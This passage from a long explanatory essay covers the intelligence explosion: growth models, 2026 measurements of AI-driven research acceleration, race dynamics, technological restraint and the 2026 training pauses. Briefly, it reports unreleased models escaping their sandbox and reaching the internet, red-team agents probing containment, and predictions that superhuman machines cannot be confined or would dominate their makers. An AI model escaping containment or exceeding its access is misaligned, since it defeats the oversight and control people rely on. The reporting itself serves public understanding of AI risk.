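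As with the historical curves, the infinity only means the equation has stopped describing the world, because chips, electricity and training time are all finite. With m at 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months, and each later doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before it. If training and testing made every doubling take at least a month, growth would fall below the curve once A reached about 50. Capability could still double every month after that, which would multiply it by another four thousand in a year. So a physical limit rules out the infinity, but growth could still stop at either a modest level or an astonishing one.

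How quickly capability grows depends on k as well as m. If m is 1.5 but k is only 0.01, capability takes 200 years to become infinite. If m is 1 and k is 10, it never becomes infinite, but it doubles every 25 days.

It therefore matters what people mean by an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use a more practical term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for when AI systems keep speeding up progress even if the supply of human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stops growing. In this equation, that means m is above 1. Someone who means only a rapid, self-reinforcing rise would also count the 25-day doubling.

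The term "recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI does all the work by itself. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

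### Harder ideas and better researchers

Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. This lowers m, but more capable AI raises it by doing that work better.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the two effects in a model where A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a system of a given ability takes less computing power. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency, with no change in how much AI helps, sped up later gains by 0.4%. More capable AI would then have to add more than 0.6% to bring m above 1. The 0.4% is only an illustration, but economists who have studied industries from farming to semiconductors estimate that this first effect is well below 1%. Without help from AI, steady progress therefore needs a growing number of researchers.

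In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish in the shallows are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and they kept up the pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and money.

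Thorstad also doubts that intelligence would grow as fast as an explosion requires. If it grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and thinks their defenders should provide extraordinary evidence, especially since the growth of other fast-growing quantities, such as world population, has slowed.

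He also has doubts about treating intelligence as a quantity. Hardware that doubles every two years improves about 33 million times in fifty years. Anyone who thinks machine intelligence has grown in proportion should explain what it means for one machine to be 33 million times as intelligent as another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that an explosion is a serious possibility, agrees that returns are the central issue. He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi's team time to shut the reactor down. Growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach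 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky wants to know the equivalent number for intelligence, which is how much new intelligence we get by investing intelligence in making more of it. He sketches three possibilities.

In the first, the "intelligence fizzle", the number is below one. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further gain, so results grow only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of thinking would then produce about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 would add roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Chess programs show returns of this kind. According to a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, it is very plausible that machine design does too.

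In the second, the "intelligence combustion", the number is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI systems then raise economic growth gradually, because each contributes little compared with billions of people.

In the third, the "intelligence explosion", the number is far above one. Yudkowsky argues for this possibility by noting that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He adds that people could never use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to give itself more hardware and better algorithms.

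That last point is the best reply to Thorstad. His examples all involve researchers whose minds stayed much the same while their problems got harder. They show that each discovery takes more effort, but not what happens when discoveries also increase the amount of effort available. Chip makers kept progress going for decades by increasing their research effort faster than ideas became harder to find, and AI might do the same for its own development.

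Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns is weaker. It comes from a single line of apes, and he calls his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". As with Carter's hard steps, we could not have observed a failure, so that line's success may not be typical. Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has shown on these grounds that an explosion is likely, though he does not claim to have shown that it is impossible.

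The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a more recent case for high returns, summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In all three, a machine can check answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher, working around the clock at about ten times a person's speed, would do about fifty times as much work in a week.

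Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion depends a lot on how easy AI research is to check. A programmer can measure in minutes whether a change makes code run faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new design will produce a better model when the model is a thousand times larger.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and people had spent about 16 hours on each further 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 then worked on an already highly optimised version and made only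 small contributions. This result fits the apple-picking model, but it covers only one task, and more capable models may find harder improvements.

### Chips, experiments and people

Even a machine with endless good ideas would need other resources to make use of them, most obviously computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a thousand times as many researchers had to share the same chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. They could choose more carefully which ideas to test, and perhaps learn more from smaller experiments, but nobody knows how much that would help. One attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

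Better algorithms may also need larger computers before they help. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The real dependence on computing power is presumably weaker. It may also exist because researchers expected computing power to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would work well without that growth.

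Time is a separate limit, because a faster mind cannot make an outside process finish sooner. In his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers a society of minds running on computers that all double in speed. People outside see everything in that society happen twice as fast. The minds inside notice no change in themselves, because their thoughts, conversations and clocks have all sped up together, but the outside world now seems to move at half speed. Outsiders could therefore see an explosion while the minds inside experience ordinary progress.

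If m is 1.5 in the growth equation and capability consists entirely of speed, minds at A = 100 think a hundred times as fast as they did at the start. People outside see A reach 100 in 1.8 years, while the minds inside live through 18 years of their own time. For them, growth follows the slower curve with m at 0.5, so they experience no runaway. But at A = 100, a month-long training run outside their simulated world would seem to them to take more than eight years. The faster they think, the more of their time they spend waiting, unless they can do without such runs.

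Tasks that people still do would also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, the project would finish only ten times as fast, however capable the AI became. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, the staff who review code have already become the bottleneck as the company's AI model, Claude, writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Automating the review would move the bottleneck elsewhere, perhaps to deciding which research is worth doing.

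Bottlenecks of this kind can limit an acceleration to a short spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. The total time falls quickly at first, but it can't fall below 50 hours. Improvement would resume if AI learned to speed up the other process too.

Some feedback raises m instead. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data to build still more capable AI. This loop is slower than a software loop because it requires new factories and power stations. But it means that a shortage of chips today need not be permanent.

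METR concludes in its note that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. That is a fair summary of the theory, but the value of m still has to be measured.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

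Anthropic produced this measure itself, largely with its own model. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude analyzed how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss easily, but it measures who does the work, not how quickly the work produces better models. If the remaining tasks are the slow ones, they will limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

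Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop more directly. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. From past models, they worked out that gaining one point takes algorithms roughly 15% more efficient. They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brought the same percentage increase in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each new point must therefore add at least 15% to research effort.

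They compared this threshold with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By the spring of 2026, engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it was getting stronger.

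Small changes in the inputs can reverse that answer. One estimate the researchers cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But they also cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is only about 2% to 4% a point, which would leave the loop between three and a half and seven times too weak. These workers were not all AI researchers, so their answers may be a poor guide to the leading laboratories. The calculation shows which quantities to measure, but we cannot yet use it to determine whether m is above or below 1.

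In late September, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons, as Noahpinion summarises them, were that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns would weaken each gain, that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

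Newer evidence has weakened the last of these reasons. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in September, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 times in the documentation for a later Haiku model. Neither estimate amounted to a sustained doubling.

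METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the first detailed assessment by outsiders. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop it. People still directed the research, and most of the benefit came from their use of AI as an assistant.

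METR had eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview staff, which was far better access than earlier outside researchers had. But the scores came from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and included unreleased models. thezvi notes that with the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, in the spring of 2026, and that its rate did not otherwise change. Naam's reading was therefore reasonable given the data he had.

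Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

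The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Early in November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. A best estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with either view.

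A doubled rate of progress does not show that m is above 1. AI help could have raised k instead, which would make progress faster without making it keep accelerating. The inputs to research also grew throughout the year. Training computing kept growing, though no faster than before, and by August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to AI coding work rose a hundredfold in six months. A company can gain a lot by multiplying its agents like this for a while, but once they use most of its computers, their share cannot keep growing.

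*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which research gets harder, and when it is above one, improvements amplify one another. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below one. The number can also rise above one before anyone sees progress accelerate, so the absence of visible acceleration is weak evidence of safety.

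The interviews are weak evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated is 15% a point, which doubles productivity in five points, so the reported gain would pass it if the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and even if staff do their own tasks twelve times faster, the whole laboratory speeds up by less because it still has to wait for experiments to run. A better test would give some research teams a stronger model and others a weaker one, with the same number of chips, and compare their results.

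Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each further gain in AI capability had cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both results can be true, because progress can speed up while becoming more expensive, as long as someone can pay for it. Even without an explosion, Smith expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years if it keeps improving at its present steady rate.

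## Can people and governments stop or slow it?

Two of the defeaters Chalmers named, disinclination and active prevention, are human decisions. Anyone who calls an intelligence explosion inevitable is therefore predicting that people will not refuse, or will not refuse for long.

Some people building AI accept that prediction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point". He is one unnamed man, and working on a technology does not make someone a good judge of politics. But engineers who think refusing to build it would change nothing have little reason to refuse, so their belief can make superintelligence harder to stop.

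### The argument from competition

In 1993 Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and gave what is now the standard reason for this belief. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He also expected built-in safety rules to fail under competition, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

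This argument works well for ordinary automation. A country that banned power looms would have lost its cloth trade to countries that allowed them. The argument is weaker for a machine that its owners may be unable to control. Vinge himself thought that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined, and if he was right, the country that builds one first may gain nothing. If all governments believed this, and knew that the others did too, they would have good reason to stop. They would keep racing if they disagreed about the danger, if each thought it alone could manage the machine, or if none could see what the others were doing. Those conditions are common, but evidence and inspection can change them.

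Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a broader argument that does not depend on rivalry. His technological completion conjecture says that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that general progress makes neglected projects easier. Even if nobody funds a technology for a century, better instruments and deeper understanding may eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

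Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however hard people try. Or people might keep doing research but never develop a particular technology. The conjecture also doesn't apply if civilisation collapses and research ends.

He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This matters because someone has to start an intelligence explosion. A company could own a system that can do AI research by itself and never let it do so. The conjecture also gives no dates, so we can't use it to judge whether to expect an explosion in ten years or ten thousand.

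### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of competition in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

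Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

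s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2, e at 1 and five teams, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
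| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can only make up for it by taking risks, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge can't tell when taking risks would help them win. Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner will probably be a very capable team with no need to gamble.

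This creates a problem for safety agreements. Rivals need inspections to trust one another, but inspectors may learn how close each rival is to success, and that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. One solution might be for inspectors to report only whether a company follows the rules, not how capable its systems are.

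The model cannot show that an explosion is inevitable, because it assumes that every team races and that one of them wins. In the model, no team can drop out and no government can stop the race. It helps explain why a race might end badly, but showing that the race must continue requires a separate argument.

### Soon or eventually

"Inevitable" can mean that something will happen soon or that it will happen at some point. If the yearly chance of someone triggering an intelligence explosion stays constant, however small, an explosion is inevitable in the second sense. Suppose the chance is 2% a year. An explosion becomes more likely than not after about 34 years, and the chance of avoiding one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, over a century and less than one in 500 million over a thousand years. If the yearly chance were only 0.2%, the chance of avoiding one would be 82% over a century and about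 13% over a thousand years.

Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every decade. The chance of never triggering an explosion is

0.98¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰ × … ≈ 0.67

There is a 67% chance that an intelligence explosion never happens, even though the chance of one in any given year never reaches zero. Of the 33% chance that it does happen, 18 percentage points fall in the first decade, so early restraint matters most.

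An explosion can be avoided forever only if its yearly chance falls fast enough. If the chance were 2% in the first year, 1% in the second, two-thirds of 1% in the third and so on, an explosion would be certain to happen eventually, but there would still be about a 75% chance of avoiding one for a million years. Knowing that an explosion is inevitable eventually may therefore not help us predict the next few centuries.

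These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the yearly chance would rise without intervention, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more groups try. Some might succeed by accident; Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved. For the chance to fall each year, institutions would have to become stricter faster than the technology spreads.

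Several kinds of institution could help stop or slow an intelligence explosion. A national regulator could license the largest training runs, which is practical while they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Export authorities could control where advanced chips go. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could warn of a runaway before it began. Rival governments could set up an international inspectorate, as they did for nuclear material. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests mandatory safety standards and testing, or a pause in developing the most powerful systems. She thinks an explosion becomes far more likely if companies decide to automate AI research, so that decision is an obvious one to regulate.

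### Technologies that people held back

People have held back from using some technologies they knew how to use, such as germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child's descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws. In the five years after the sentence, no other team announced such a birth, although the editing tool is cheap and laboratories worldwide have it.

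This is evidence that people don't always do whatever is possible as soon as they can. But the rules did not stop the first person who was determined to break them. That failure affected a few children and did not lead to a wave of imitators, whereas one failure might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

Biological weapons are a harder test, because states wanted them for war. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat,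 and it was 1992 before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

The treaty didn't provide for routine inspections, so the Soviet Union could cheat for almost two decades. Vinge's argument implies that one side would cheat like this and that the other would start again to avoid falling behind. The United States did not start again, although its officials suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. One reason is that it lost little by giving up these weapons. Germs are difficult to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons.

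Holding back means giving up much more with AI, because each improvement can bring in money and military advantage long before anyone reaches superintelligence. But inspection could be easier, because a large data centre needs as much power as a city, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Inspection will get harder if better algorithms let people train the same systems on fewer chips.

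### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI laboratories signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They agreed with Vinge about the pressure but did not conclude that slowing down was impossible.

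Some of their employers then paused work briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running it safely). In September, another of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

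Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company would put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to working on safety, security and compliance. But smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing less than two weeks earlier, so it now had public shareholders who might object to a longer delay.

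These pauses show that a leading company can stop a training run during a race without a law forcing it to, but not that it would stop for a year or wait while a rival overtook it. Each company chose how much work to stop and when to start again. With a yearly chance of 2%, six weeks without any risk would lower the total by only about 0.2 percentage points. A pause helps more if the company uses it to make later years safer, as OpenAI tried to do by repairing its defences. Outsiders cannot always confirm such repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), had not verified the company's fixes.

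A joint slowdown would give each company less reason to fear its rivals, but American competition law may forbid it. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Within a week, four people who paid for AI subscriptions had sued the companies. They argued that an agreement to progress more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, but did not object to each company slowing down on its own.

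Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on the pace of development, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to work together on safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the official 2014 guidance is about sharing information on cyber threats and does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development. Antitrust law may therefore add to the pressure to race, and legislators could remove that part of the pressure.

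In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for compulsory rules. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he proposed risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in the laboratories, and suggested that the government could have the power to block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would limit the self-improvement loop to at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The time between generations could not keep shrinking, but each generation could still bring a large improvement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass humans before laboratories prove that their safeguards work.

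David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford such costs and small companies cannot. He has a point, since the companies asking for the rules would find them easiest to follow. But the danger could still be real, and a law could exempt small models. That would carry some risk too, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

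Eleven weeks after the first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the subject. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that on 19 November President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his name for AI in general). In the same speech, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said that people must manage its bad elements carefully. In September he had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the argument from competition, but as president he has more power than almost anyone to change the conditions under which companies and countries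 compete.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.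 None of these reported agreements limits how capable a system either country may train.

Three days before that meeting, the United States announced tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that companies would need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for firms based in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. The United States is therefore willing to restrict computing power abroad, but it has done so to stay ahead of China rather than to slow both countries down. A joint limit would require it to restrict its own companies too, and each government would need a way to check the other's data centres.

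## Would non-organic intelligence replace organic intelligence, and would it be the last stage?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and even a strict law might hold for only a few decades, but Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, considers far longer periods. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), he argues that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligent life has already gone from biological to artificial intelligence. Bacteria, forests and young civilisations like ours would still exist, but biological beings like us would be a small minority of intelligent life.

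### Why old civilisations might be artificial

Dick starts from three premises:

1. Civilisations on other planets could be billions of years old.
2. A technological civilisation lasts more than a hundred years, and probably much longer.
3. Over long periods, cultural evolution (change in what a society knows, makes and teaches) overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

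The first premise comes from astronomy. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, when there were already enough heavy elements to form rocky planets. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first civilisations could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. The ages of the stars are fairly secure, but the five-billion-year estimate is based only on Earth. If Carter was right about hard steps, most planets never produce intelligence. Dick accepts this limit and claims only that if other civilisations exist, many should be very old.

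The second premise is harder to support. Our civilisation, the only example we have, has used radio for about a century. Dick notes that an asteroid or comet big enough to bring down civilisation might hit the Earth every 300,000 years or so, and that extinctions like the dinosaurs' come tens of millions of years apart. A civilisation that spread into space could survive both. He thinks it unduly pessimistic to suppose that people could completely destroy civilisation themselves. An AI that killed its makers and survived them would not count against his argument, because it would be a postbiological civilisation too.

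His argument doesn't depend on civilisations lasting very long. He expects a civilisation to pass through a stage of cyborgs and genetically engineered people if it survives 100 to 1,000 years after inventing computers. If it survives longer, he thinks it will almost certainly become postbiological. If civilisations can last a billion years and are biological for only the first thousand, only one in a million is biological at any given time.

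That figure does not depend on most civilisations surviving. Suppose 99 out of 100 die after 500 years and the other lasts a billion. The 99 spend a total of 49,500 years as biological civilisations. The survivor is biological for its first 1,000 years and a machine civilisation for the rest, so about one civilisation in 20,000 is biological at any time.

Dick's estimate assumes that almost no long-lived civilisations stay biological. If one in a thousand civilisations that last a billion years stayed biological, the biological share would be about one in a thousand, a thousand times his estimate. His conclusion therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

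### Do societies always improve intelligence?

Dick supports the third premise with what he calls the Intelligence Principle. It holds that the effort to preserve and increase knowledge and intelligence drives cultural change more than anything else, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He adds that any society able to increase its intelligence would do so, or would put itself at risk by failing to.

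This is too strong as a claim about what societies want. Societies pay for schools and laboratories, but they also value safety, religion, fairness and leisure, and sometimes put these first. Most countries forbid parents to edit their embryos' genes for any purpose, including intelligence. Natural selection doesn't always favour intelligence either, because brains use a lot of energy. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to swim, then breaks most of it down after settling on a rock.

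The warning about peril is more convincing, because it concerns which societies survive rather than what they want. Dick's example is *Homo sapiens*, whose intelligence helped it outcompete other human species. But a society is in danger only if it has rivals. A planet could decline to build superintelligence and lose nothing to competitors if its nearest neighbours were thousands of light years away and its own countries had made a lasting agreement or lived under what Bostrom calls a singleton.

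A society can keep improving intelligence without being replaced by machines. It might improve its members' brains, or build intelligent systems that remain tools. Dick quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who doubted that such systems would remain tools. In 1966, decades before anyone could test it, they predicted that any biological society that built highly intelligent automata would have to accept domination by them, unless it kept the automata much less intelligent than itself and regularly destroyed them or wiped their memories.

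Dick acknowledges that his Intelligence Principle has little support, since social scientists have no accepted theory of cultural evolution and we can only extrapolate from current trends. He also grants that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate moral resistance to replacing the species, but he expects that resistance to weaken over the centuries. This repeats the reasoning about small yearly chances, and it fails if societies become steadily better at holding back. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), the futurist John Smart goes much further, calling postbiological life "an inevitable development" on every Earth-like planet. The Intelligence Principle gives a reason to expect many civilisations to build thinking machines, but it falls far short of showing that all of them do.

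### Neurons and chips

Replacement would be more likely if machines were better than brains at everything. An essay in Scientific American argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that we may already be close to those limits, and that computers don't face them. The approximate figures below favour machines in some respects and living things in others.

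| | Organic | Non-organic |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 120 metres a second in the fastest nerves | 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | 20 watts for a human brain | 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 |
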